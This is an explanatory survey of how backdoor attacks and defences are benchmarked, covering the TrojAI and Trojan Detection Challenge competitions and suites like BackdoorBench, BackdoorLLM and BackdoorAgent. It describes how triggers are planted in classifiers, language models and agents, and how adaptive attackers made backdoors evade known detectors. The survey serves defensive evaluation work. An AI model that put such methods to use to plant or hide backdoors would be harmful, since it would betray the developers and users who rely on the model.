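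The largest competition for backdoor detectors is TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Its organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks including image recognition, text analysis and malware detection. In each round, entrants received some models for developing a detector. They then submitted a program, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran offline on hidden models. Because entrants could submit about twice a day, they might gradually have fitted their programs to the hidden models, so the organisers kept a third set in reserve. The organisers found signs of overfitting to the public models, but not to the hidden ones.

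TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = average of −ln(probability that the detector gave to the correct answer)

Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are penalised heavily. In one image round, a team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties that the organisers eventually made AUC the main score. AUC showed more clearly how well a detector separated backdoored models from clean ones, but a high AUC doesn't mean that the detector's probabilities can be trusted.

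Trigger inversion and weight analysis both did well. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model give a suspicious answer, while weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the parameters. Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results for a Purdue University team, with an AUC of at least 0.90 in all 12 rounds. A weight-analysis method scored 0.99 in the first malware round but only 0.72 in the third. Four teams had a perfect AUC in a round on language models, but that round had only 12 hidden models.

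The organisers ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. Many that had done well in their own round did poorly on the others, though one team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models.

Scores were even higher in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. Its detection task, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored in ways meant to be hard to detect. The winner's AUC was 0.9998, compared with 0.737 for the best of three well-known detectors. Finding out what a backdoor did was harder. The best entry named the target label correctly for 98.6% of backdoored models, but its estimates of the trigger's location overlapped only modestly with the true location, with an average intersection over union of 28.4%. The competition was also small. *Trojan horse hunt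 in deep forecasting models* (2026), which describes a later competition run by the European Space Agency, reports that up to 18 teams took part in the 2022 detection task.

### Finding a trigger that nobody planted

Trigger inversion can mislead because a clean model may also have inputs that reliably produce a wrong answer. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. False positives were a persistent problem in TrojAI, partly because detectors flagged such weaknesses, or ordinary errors, as backdoors.

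The 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge measured the difference between finding a trigger that works and finding the planted one. Entrants received a language model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. They saw all the target texts but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The score was the average of two measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

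- Recall compares each planted trigger with the most similar one that the entrant proposed, using the overlap between their words.
- The reverse-engineered attack success rate measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when it receives the proposed trigger.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that a high success rate was much easier to achieve than high recall. Entrants could find text that made the model produce the target, but it was rarely the attacker's trigger. The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, roughly what one would get by picking random sentences that resembled the known triggers.

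An evaluator who counts any working trigger as a detection may overestimate the detector. Running the same search on clean models would show how often it finds a working trigger where nobody planted one. Removing the trigger that the search found may leave the planted one active, so a repair has to be tested with the original trigger.

### Benchmarks made of typical backdoors

A detector can also do well in a competition because the backdoored models resemble one another. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors, two based on trigger inversion and one on weight statistics. On 140 text classifiers from TrojAI, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0% to 17% of clean ones.

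They then trained their own backdoored models on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, varying how intensely the models learned from the poisoned data. Both higher and lower intensity made backdoors harder to detect than the usual intensity did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. That count is weak evidence by itself, since 18 coin tosses would give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. But some of the drops in detection were very large. On a hate-speech dataset, the weight-based detector's true positive rate fell from 100% to 0%.

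The average ASR was at least 74% in every setting and clean accuracy hardly changed, so failed backdoors don't explain the result. A better explanation is that benchmarks build their backdoored models with a narrow range of typical training settings, and detectors learn what those models look like. Average benchmark scores also hid other weaknesses. One of the trigger-inversion detectors found almost none of the backdoors in film-review classifiers, even at the usual intensity.

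Yan and colleagues used only one type of language model, and in these experiments they measured only the true positive rate. A complete test would include clean models trained with the same range of intensities, to check whether detectors respond to unusual training rather than to backdoors. The TrojAI organisers found a similar weakness in many of the submitted detectors, which were extremely sensitive to changes in how the models had been trained.

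TrojAI's selection rules also excluded weak backdoors. In the round on language models, for example, every trigger needed an ASR above 95%. The organisers later tried the four best detectors, which had all scored a perfect AUC, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about chance. In an earlier round on question answering, however, the median drop in AUC on weaker backdoors was less than 0.05. With so few language models, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

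### Testing published defences again

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and also recorded how researchers had tested each defence. About 73% of the papers used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, though the review is inconsistent about whether that figure includes papers that also used other datasets. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and most didn't discuss how it affected a model without a backdoor.

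Abad and colleagues then tested about 15 of the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with five attacks, four types of network and several poisoning rates. The more than 3,000 experiments took over 170 days of computing time. These are some of the averages for CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 5% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% |
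| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.2% | 87.9% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.8% | 17.4% |

BadExpert preserved accuracy but hardly stopped the attacks. AIBD had the lowest ASR of the five but, as with Narcissus, ruined the classifiers. PDB and NAD offered the best compromise, though about a fifth of triggered images still produced the target label.

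The ranking changed completely on ImageNet-1K. Metasift, which had ruined the CIFAR-100 models, was the only defence that worked, with an ASR of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. NAD severely reduced accuracy, and PDB didn't finish within ten hours. A practitioner who chose a defence from its results on small images could therefore pick one that is too slow to use, and couldn't learn this from a paper that leaves out the running time.

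Post-defence ASR also varied between identical runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, it fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy was stable for most.

They used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimated some of the defences. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a published defence performs on a new problem without tuning than of the best it could achieve. Performance without tuning is often what matters to a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because without triggered inputs they can't measure ASR and use it to choose settings.

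### Evading a list of defences

Attack papers often show that a new backdoor evades several published detectors, and some conclude that it is undetectable. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge directly tested whether that conclusion follows.

In one task, entrants had to train 200 backdoored digit classifiers that three known detectors would miss. Each backdoor needed an ASR above 97%, so entrants couldn't win with backdoors that barely worked. The score was the highest AUC among the three detectors. It was 0.94 for ordinary backdoors and between 0.49 and 0.54 for the three best entries, about the same as guessing.

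The organisers then used one of these three methods to train the backdoored half of a new set of 1,000 networks, and challenged entrants to detect which networks were backdoored. The three well-known detectors from the main detection task, only one of which had also been used to score the evasion task, did little or no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.60. But two teams had an AUC of 1.00 and a third had 0.997, so the backdoors had left clear traces that the detectors used to score the evasion task had missed.

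A company might still have been unable to find them. The networks were small, and in the first round entrants had labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks to learn from. If they had such examples in the final round too, their task was much easier than that of a defender facing a new method.

Testing an attack against a set of detectors can show only that it evades those detectors. Undetectability is a claim about every possible detector, including ones nobody has built, so it requires a proof. Yan and colleagues cite theoretical work that proves detection infeasible for some backdoors, but only under specific assumptions.

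### An attacker who knows the defence

The same competition shows why a defence needs an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to evade it. The three known detectors reached an AUC of up to 0.94 on ordinary backdoors, but the best AUC was only about 0.5 against people who knew the detectors. Attackers can often get this knowledge, since about 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed came with source code. An attacker could run a published detector on a backdoored model before releasing the model.

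About 58% of the reviewed papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Even these tests can be weak, because the researchers who propose a defence usually also design the attack on it and have little incentive to make it strong. In a competition, someone who wants the defence to fail designs the attack.

An adaptive evaluation should state what the attacker knows and can change, and how much effort went into the attack. It should report the ASR and clean accuracy of the adapted backdoor, since adapting it to evade detection may have weakened it. The defender should also be able to respond. *Game of Trojans* (2024), for example, reports a detector's AUC at several stages as the attacker adapts. A detector that fails at first but recovers after retraining may still be useful to someone who can update it regularly.

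A defender could reply that real attackers may not adapt their attacks to the defence. They may not know which defence a company uses, and an attacker who can only contribute training data can't control how the model learns from it. Many might copy a published attack. A defence that stops those attackers is worth having even if an expert could evade it.

Abad and colleagues recommend testing ordinary attacks as well as adaptive ones, because a defence that handles difficult attacks can fail on easy ones. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, had an attack success rate of 93.8% against a defence called compatibility clustering.

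However, the reply holds only if attackers who don't adapt produce backdoors like those in the benchmark. Yan and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since an attacker could train a model unusually lightly or heavily for reasons unrelated to evasion, and the detectors might still miss it. An attacker who targets one bank or ministry also has a strong reason to adapt, while one who uploads hundreds of backdoored models in the hope that a few get through may not bother.

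## Using a standard benchmark suite

Researchers who propose an attack or a defence usually test it against a few older ones, on datasets and networks they choose themselves. When Pang and colleagues introduced TrojanZoo, they gave two examples of the problems this causes. Nobody knew whether STRIP, an established method for flagging triggered inputs, worked against a newer attack called ABE. The papers on two other attacks, TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, had used triggers of different shapes, sizes and transparency, on different datasets and networks, so a reader couldn't tell whether a higher published ASR was due to the attack or the test.

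Details such as trigger placement and the amount of poisoned data can matter more than the choice of attack. FLIP lost most of its published attack success rate when Dey and Islam placed the trigger differently, and BppAttack stopped working on Tiny-ImageNet when Tajalli and colleagues poisoned less of the training data.

A benchmark suite keeps the test conditions the same for every attack and defence. It provides shared code, fixed datasets and networks, a set of poisoning rates and one formula for each metric. Some suites also publish the poisoned data and the backdoored models, so researchers can test a new defence on the same models used to test earlier ones.

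### What the suites cover

TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench (Wu and colleagues) are for image classifiers, and OpenBackdoor (Cui and colleagues, 2022) is for text classifiers. Newer suites cover models that generate text or images, or that take actions. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks on language models, and *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks on agents.

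| Suite | Type of model | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanZoo | Image classifiers | 8 | 14 |
| BackdoorBench | Image classifiers | 20 | 32 |
| BackdoorLLM | Language models | 8 | 7 |
| BackdoorVLM | Vision-language models | 12 | – |
| BackdoorDM | Diffusion models | 9 | 4 |
| BackdoorAgent | Agents | 7 | – |

Other suites are more specialised. *BackdoorMBTI* (2024) covers images, text and audio. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) covers language-model backdoors that need little or no fine-tuning, BackFed covers federated learning, and Tajalli and colleagues' benchmark compares footprints.

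TrojanZoo has six measures of attack performance because Pang and colleagues thought ASR and the drop in clean accuracy were not enough to describe an attack. These two figures do not show how well an attack can trade one for the other, or what happens when somebody adapts the model to a new task. Attacks with a lower ASR tended to carry over better to new tasks, so a ranking by ASR alone could mislead an attacker who plans to publish a model for others to reuse. Pang and colleagues also found that a single-pixel trigger often achieved an ASR above 95%. Unlike the TrojAI competition, which kept its attacks secret and fixed, TrojanZoo lets users see which attack a defence fails against and modify that attack.

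OpenBackdoor also scores the poisoned text itself. It measures stealth by perplexity and grammar errors, and uses similarity to the original text to check whether the meaning has stayed the same.

### From a configuration to a leaderboard entry

BackdoorBench's leaderboard shows the results of attacks against defences. An entry for BadNets against a simple fine-tuning defence comes about as follows:

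1. The user selects CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 network, BadNets and a poisoning rate of 5%.
2. The code picks 2,500 of the 50,000 training images at random, adds the patch, changes the labels and saves the poisoned dataset.
3. It trains the network with a basic recipe, without extra techniques for improving accuracy, and measures clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy (the share of triggered images that still get their true label).
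4. The defence receives the backdoored model and clean images amounting to 5% of the training data, and continues training on them.
5. The code measures the same three rates again and combines the changes into two scores.
6. Wu and colleagues put the result on the leaderboard and offer the poisoned data and the models for download.

The scores are the defence effectiveness rate (DER) and the robust improvement rate (RIR):

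DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

RIR = (rise in robust accuracy − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

A change in the opposite direction counts as zero. Suppose a backdoored model has an ASR of 95%, clean accuracy of 93% and robust accuracy of 4%. Three defences could then give these results:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
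| Does nothing | 95% | 93% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repairs the model well | 5% | 90% | 86% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Makes the model always answer "frog" | 0% | 10% | 11% | 0.56 | 0.12 |

A DER of 0.5 therefore means that the defence achieved nothing, not that it half worked. The ruined model gets a slightly better DER than the untouched one because DER gives equal weight to a point of ASR and a point of accuracy. The damage shows up in RIR, since a model that always predicts "frog" rarely gives triggered images their true label. If a defence raises the ASR, that alone also can't bring DER below 0.5.

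BackdoorBench includes more methods than its published evaluation covers. Wu and colleagues ran 12 of the 20 attacks against 16 of the 32 defences, on four datasets and four types of network at five poisoning rates. A complete set would have 15,360 results:

12 × 16 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 15,360

The benchmark includes 11,492 results, so about a quarter of the combinations are missing. Some are impossible, such as a clean-label attack that poisons 5% of CIFAR-100, where each class is only 1% of the data. Because of these gaps, an average over the available results may cover different settings for different attacks.

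### Two findings from BackdoorBench

One of the main findings is that poisoning more of the data can make an attack easier to defend against. Wu and colleagues tested ABL, a defence that looks for training images the network learns unusually quickly, against a version of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. None of the 500 images that ABL isolated was poisoned when 5% of the data was poisoned, but all 500 were when the rate was 10%. Several defences based on fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, in which the ASR remaining after the defence first rose with the poisoning rate, then dropped sharply at the highest rate.

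The example is more extreme than it looks, because 10% of CIFAR-10 is the entire target class. The network never saw an image of that class without the trigger, and Turner and colleagues found that such a network misclassifies the whole class when the trigger is missing. This may be why the backdoored model classified only 92% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at a 10% poisoning rate, compared with 99% at 5%. The general pattern is better supported than this comparison, since it appeared with several attacks and defences.

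Wu and colleagues also measured how steeply a model's loss (its error) rises when its weights change slightly, using the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. A low value means that small weight changes raise the loss only slightly. Most backdoored networks had low values on clean images, but WaNet's was 176.2, which they took as a sign that a backdoor can also affect how a network learns ordinary images. This fits the unusually large drops in accuracy that Tajalli and colleagues measured for WaNet.

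### What the suites for generative models and agents found

BackdoorLLM includes more than 200 experiments with four kinds of attack. The attacks poison the fine-tuning data, edit the weights, alter the model's internal activations or plant a false reasoning step in the prompt.

Li and colleagues found that weight editing worked less well on larger models. When they edited GPT-2 to label film reviews "negative" after a trigger, it did so 99.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for Llama-3-8B. But without the trigger, GPT-2 still labelled 58.9% of reviews negative, and Llama 48.1%. With two roughly balanced classes, rates near 50% suggest that the test included reviews that were already negative. The trigger raised Llama's rate by only about 13 points, but a reader who saw just the 60.7% would think the attack had worked more often than not.

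Larger models seemed more vulnerable to attacks on reasoning. BadChain uses worked examples in the prompt to make the model multiply its answer by 2.1 when a trigger appears. On school maths problems, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's exact answer 8.6% of the time and Llama-3-70B 84.4%. However, a model can only give that answer if it first solves the problem correctly, and without the attack the two models solved 21.2% and 88.5% of the problems. The false multiplication step appeared in 82.5% of the smaller model's responses and 99.2% of the larger one's, so most of the difference in exact answers probably reflects mathematical ability.

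For image generators, Lin and colleagues added a measure of how many of the prompt's other details an attack preserves. Their test attacks were meant to replace a dog with a cat. TPA succeeded 96.8% of the time, but its images kept only 5.5% of the other details. Someone who asked for a dog on a red sofa would usually notice that the sofa was missing too. EvilEdit succeeded only 61.1% of the time, but it preserved 85.3% of the details and took 17 seconds to plant.

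These success rates came from GPT-4o, which answered questions about each image. With an image classifier as the judge, EvilEdit's ASR was 37.1%, lower than the 43.3% for another attack, DB. With GPT-4o, DB's ASR was 51.3%, which was lower than EvilEdit's. Attacks tested on the same suite are therefore comparable only if everyone also uses the same judge.

An attack on an agent can succeed without stopping the agent from completing its task. Feng and colleagues planted triggers in an agent's plans, its memory or the output of its tools, and measured attack success and task completion on the same runs. An attack on the memory of a GPT-4o-mini coding agent succeeded 98.0% of the time, and the agent still completed 56.7% of its tasks, compared with 59.0% without an attack. A user who checked only whether the code worked would have little reason to suspect an attack. Because the same run can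 count toward both, ASR and task accuracy can add up to more than 100%, unlike ASR and robust accuracy for a classifier.

### Unequal access and unequal settings

Even with shared code, a leaderboard can rank attacks that assume very different attacker powers. BackdoorBench includes BadNets, which needs only poisoned data, alongside WaNet and BppAttack, which need control of training. TrojanZoo includes ESB, which adds a module to the network, so a simple check of the network's design would reveal it.

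The maintainers address this by labelling each attack. Li and colleagues list whether an attack needs the training data, the weights or other internal information, and rate its practicality from low to high. Feng and colleagues mark five of their seven attacks as requiring inside access and two as working without it. These labels let readers compare attacks with similar requirements, but they don't change the scores.

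Default settings can also favour one attack. In *BackdoorVLM*, a small patch meant to make a model refuse requests had an ASR of 0.0% with about 1% of the data poisoned, while a pattern blended into the whole image had 97.3%. With 5% poisoned, the patch reached 99.3%, so its score on a leaderboard would depend heavily on the poisoning rate used.

Tuning the settings separately for each attack avoids this problem, but some attacks may then get more tuning than others. Li and colleagues used the same training settings for all five data-poisoning attacks. For the attack on internal activations, they searched for the best strength for each model and type of prompt. For BadChain, they put the trigger in all eight worked examples for the school maths problems, which is more examples than in the original study.

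The same problem affects defences. One defence in BackdoorLLM changes only the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Li and colleagues tried values from 0 to 3 and found that 0.5 worked best against one backdoor and 3.0 against another. A real defender couldn't choose the best value without the trigger. A temperature of 3.0 would also usually make the text incoherent, but the reported perplexity is the same as without the defence, so it evidently wasn't measured on text generated at that temperature.

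Wu and colleagues varied the settings and found that most attacks and defences are sensitive to a few of them, and that some defences work well only with particular values. An evaluator can use such tests to see whether a small change would reverse a ranking, in which case the leaderboard position means little.

### Averages that combine unlike results

An attack's average score over a suite's defences can combine results that assume defenders with very different resources. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning needs clean images, ABL needs the poisoned training data and CLP needs only the finished model. A company that downloaded a model without its training data couldn't use ABL, so the company should exclude ABL's results when estimating its risk.

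Averages over tasks can be just as misleading. Feng and colleagues report that planning attacks on Claude had an average ASR of 10.4%. The figure is the average for coding, question answering and driving, although they describe it as covering all tasks. On the fourth task, using websites, the same attack succeeded 97.4% of the time. Including it triples the average:

(1.0 + 16.5 + 13.7 + 97.4) ÷ 4 ≈ 32.2%

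Neither average shows that an agent is fairly safe on three tasks and almost completely vulnerable on the fourth. The paper's abstract also calls them "trigger persistence", which sounds like a measure of how long a trigger's influence lasts.

BackdoorLLM shows why results for different payloads need separate columns. A defence called CROW cut the average ASR to 4.7% when the payload was a fixed refusal, but left it at 85.6% when the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to suppress than harmful answers that vary with the request.

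A mistake in a suite's table can spread to work that cites it. For the harmful-request backdoor, BackdoorLLM's table of defences gives an average ASR of 96.1% before any defence. This average and the five results behind it are identical to those for a different task, misclassifying film reviews. Elsewhere in the paper, the results for harmful requests average 84.2%. Fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning, a changed temperature and CROW all seem to reduce the ASR by 10 to 13 points from the incorrect 96.1% baseline, but none of them changes it by more than 1.5 points from 84.2%. Only CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes, clearly helped, with an ASR of 42.2%. Anyone who builds on a suite's results should therefore check a few averages against the individual figures.

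### When every attack scores nearly 100%

A benchmark can't rank attacks that all succeed almost every time. These are the results in *BackdoorVLM* for three text triggers in the model LLaVA-1.5, with about 1% of the data poisoned:

| Target behaviour | One word | Several words | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Add the attacker's text to the answer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
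| Comply with harmful requests | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Describe a different image | 98.4% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Replace one concept with another | 73.0% | 61.2% | 53.1% |

The first four rows show that all three triggers work, but not which is best. Only the last row separates them clearly, and the sentence trigger ranks last there despite having the highest score in the row above. An average over all five rows would depend almost entirely on the last one.

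A high ASR also doesn't always show what a model has learned. Some attacks in the suite trained models on a combination of text and image triggers. On the refusal task, these attacks had ASRs of 99.8% to 100% with both triggers present, but the text alone worked just as well and the image alone never worked. Testing each trigger separately therefore showed that the models had learned a text backdoor, which the usual ASR misses because it is measured with both triggers present.

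A suite can make attacks distinguishable again by using harder target behaviours, less poisoned data, or tests after a defence has been applied. BackdoorBench includes poisoning rates as low as 0.1% and scores each attack against many defences. BadNets was generally easy to remove, while Blend, an equally old attack, withstood most defences on all four datasets. The defences also did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on the three datasets with fewer classes, so a suite that used only CIFAR-10 would have made them look better than they are.

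### Choosing a suite that is still maintained

A suite becomes less useful when nobody adds new attacks or keeps its code working. BackdoorBench has the clearest record of growth. It had 8 attacks and 9 defences in its first version in 2022, 16 and 27 in January 2024, and 20 and 32 later that year. Wu and colleagues describe it as a long-term project with a stable team and plan to extend it to language and other generative models. Li and colleagues also promise to keep adding methods to BackdoorLLM. They acknowledge that their tests of defences cover only data poisoning and mostly single-turn conversations. *BackdoorVLM* lists weak support for testing defences as a limitation.

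Such promises don't show that a suite is active today. Before choosing one, an evaluator should check when its code last changed, whether it runs with current software and whether it includes recent attacks. Reproducing one published result first is also a good precaution, because a changed library or default setting can alter the ASR without causing an error. An evaluator who adds a new attack should publish the exact code version and all settings, or the new result will be as hard to compare as those from separate papers.

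## Testing whether published success rates hold in realistic conditions

A benchmark suite lets researchers compare attacks under the same conditions, but those conditions may be very different from those of a real attack. A published success rate can be too high because the test code contains an error, the attack works with only one training recipe, the test assumes the attacker has implausible access, or researchers never tested the trigger when it was shrunk, faded or badly lit. It can also be too low, because researchers often test a simple version of an attack that a determined attacker would improve.

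### Errors in the test code

Federated learning has a server and many participants, called clients, who train the shared model together. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, built a benchmark of 14 backdoor attacks and 17 defences for this setting. They found errors in the original code of several attacks:

- Most attacks added the trigger after the image had gone through preprocessing, although a real attacker can change only the image itself.
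- A3FL, which optimises its trigger during training, allowed pixel values from −2 to 2. Dao and colleagues object that valid values lie between 0 and 1.
- Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it. A high ASR could therefore partly reflect memorised examples.
- 3DFed, which is meant to evade defences, included a faulty version of a defence called DeepSight that was much worse at detecting malicious updates than it should have been.

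Adding the trigger after preprocessing can distort the result in either direction. Suppose preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from each pixel value and divides by 0.25, so that black (0) becomes −2 and white (1) becomes 2. If the code writes a "white" patch with the value 1, the patch corresponds to an original value of 0.75, which is light grey, so the trigger is weaker than intended. If it writes 3, the patch is brighter than white, and no image file could contain it.

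The same example shows why the objection to A3FL depends on the preprocessing. A limit of −2 to 2 allows impossible triggers if the code only scales pixels to between 0 and 1, but it is the correct range if the code also standardises them as above.

Dao and colleagues report that correcting an error in A3FL's range weakened the attack significantly, but they don't say by how much. In their benchmark, A3FL still had an attack success rate of 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The error therefore can't account for most of the attack's success on CIFAR-10.

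IBA, which trains a separate network to generate its triggers, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on CIFAR-10. But optimised triggers of this kind had an ASR of up to 60% on clean models, so the attack success rate difference could be as low as 40 percentage points.

### Attacks that depend on the training recipe

Correct code can still give a misleading ASR if the attack works only under the conditions its inventors chose. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* for two clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues' attack and the hidden-trigger attack. The latter keeps its patch out of the training data by using poisoned images that look ordinary but produce nearly the same internal activations as images with the patch.

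They recreated each attack's original test and then changed one condition at a time. Each setting had 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes, and the success rate is the share of trials in which the attack worked:

| Condition | Turner and colleagues' attack | Hidden-trigger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training with data augmentation | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
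| Smaller distortion of the poisoned images | 10% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning a network first trained on other images | 2% | 25% |
| Victim with a design the attacker didn't use | 86% | 2% |

The standard error is at most 5 points, so most of these drops are far too large to be due to chance, though the 10-point drop for the hidden-trigger attack with a smaller distortion is an exception. The 86% in the last row is the original result, because Turner and colleagues' test already used one design to craft the poison and a different one for the victim.

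The most important change is probably data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. This is standard practice because it makes classifiers more accurate. A flip moves a corner patch to the opposite corner, and a crop can remove it, so the network sees a less consistent trigger. Putting the patch in all four corners might help, as it apparently did for FLIP. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the original paper on the clean-label attack included augmentation in some experiments, so the 1% may not apply to every version of the attack.

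Small changes to the trigger also mattered. Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded 86% of the time with its own 3-by-3-pixel patch, but only 2% of the time with the hidden-trigger attack's patch shrunk to the same size. Enlarging its own patch to 5-by-5 pixels raised the success rate to 97%.

Dataset size can change an attack's success rate even if the poisoning rate stays the same. With 1% of the data poisoned, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded in 4% of trials with 20,000 training images, 30% with 30,000, 68% with 40,000 and 92% with 50,000. This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned images often matters more than the poisoning rate, although the amount of clean data also changed.

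An attack that works on a classifier too inaccurate to deploy may not work on a better one, so low accuracy on clean images can be a sign of an unrealistic test. In the hidden-trigger attack's original setting, the network classified only about 77% of clean test images correctly. A ResNet-18 with standard training and augmentation reached 95.0%, compared with 87.1% without augmentation.

This fragility doesn't seem to extend to all backdoors. The clean ResNet18 of Tajalli and colleagues was 94.7% accurate, so they probably used augmentation too, yet BadNets still had an ASR of 100% on ResNet18 with only 150 mislabelled images. The results of Schwarzschild and colleagues are therefore strong evidence about two clean-label attacks, but not about the much easier task of planting a patch with false labels.

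They also mostly kept each attack as its inventors had designed it, whereas a real attacker could adjust it to make it more effective. For example, in another experiment they tested an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen image without using a trigger. With 250 poisoned images, the attack succeeded in 17% of trials on unfamiliar networks when the attacker used one network to design the poison, and in 69% when the attacker used several.

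### Different network designs

Besides their main tests on ResNet18, Tajalli and colleagues ran most of the attacks on VGG16 and on ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
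| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |

WaNet and BppAttack were less reliable than BadNets across architectures, although all three had similar success rates on ResNet18. BppAttack's success rate was 40 points lower on the other convolutional network and only 3.5% on the transformer, ViT-Small. A trigger with no effect would score about 2% there, since a clean ViT-Small misclassified 19.4% of test images.

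The transformer's low accuracy also limits what these results show. Developers often start with a transformer already trained on a much larger image collection, and such a model might learn WaNet's warp more easily. Tuning the attack for the transformer might also help. WaNet's drop from 98.5% to 22.1% shows that its success doesn't automatically carry over to another design, but not that transformers in general resist it.

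Grond and Adap-Blend had higher attack success rates on the transformer than on ResNet18, so testing only ResNet18 would have underestimated them. Before relying on a published success rate, a company should repeat the attack on the network it uses.

### Attackers who control too many clients

An attack can also look stronger than it is when the test gives the attacker unrealistic access. In federated learning, the server usually selects only some clients for each training round, so the attacker can't count on taking part in any given round.

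The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits a trigger into fragments and has each malicious client teach the model one fragment. Its inventors assumed that the malicious clients always take part in the same rounds, at regular intervals. When Dao and colleagues selected clients at random instead, DBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for an ordinary trigger with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. This reverses the original finding that splitting the trigger makes the attack stronger.

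This is probably because the fragments rarely arrived together. The CIFAR-10 test had 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 per round. If it picked at random, two or more malicious clients would take part in only about a quarter of the rounds. When Dao and colleagues restored conditions like the original ones, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

Their own tests still assumed that the attacker controls 10% of all clients. That meant 10 clients on CIFAR-10, but about 66,000 in the test on tweets, where each of the 660,120 users was a client.

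Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that such shares are unrealistic for systems that train on people's phones. They point out that controlling 25% of the roughly one billion installations of Google's keyboard app would mean controlling 250 million devices. Drawing on surveys and discussions with experts, they suggest much lower limits:

| What the attacker can do | Suggested limit | Clients out of one billion |
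|---|---|---|
| Change the data on a device | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| Break into a device and change what it sends | 0.01% | 100,000 |

A phone costs about $25 by one estimate, so buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million before the attacker paid anyone to run them. An attacker who instead broke into that many phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

With these limits, attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy did modest damage in most cases. Changing the data on 0.1% of devices cut accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 81.4%, even without a defence. Changing what 0.01% of devices sent cut it more, to 73.4%. Simple defences, such as limiting the size of each device's update, kept the drop in accuracy below 1% in most settings, even when the attacker controlled 1% of devices.

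These experiments didn't test backdoors, so they don't show that a backdoor would also fail. A backdoor only has to change the model's answers on triggered inputs, which may take far less influence than damaging its overall accuracy. Dao and colleagues found that the A3FL backdoor attack still had a success rate of 90.0% on CIFAR-10 when update sizes were limited, but their attacker controlled 10% of clients.

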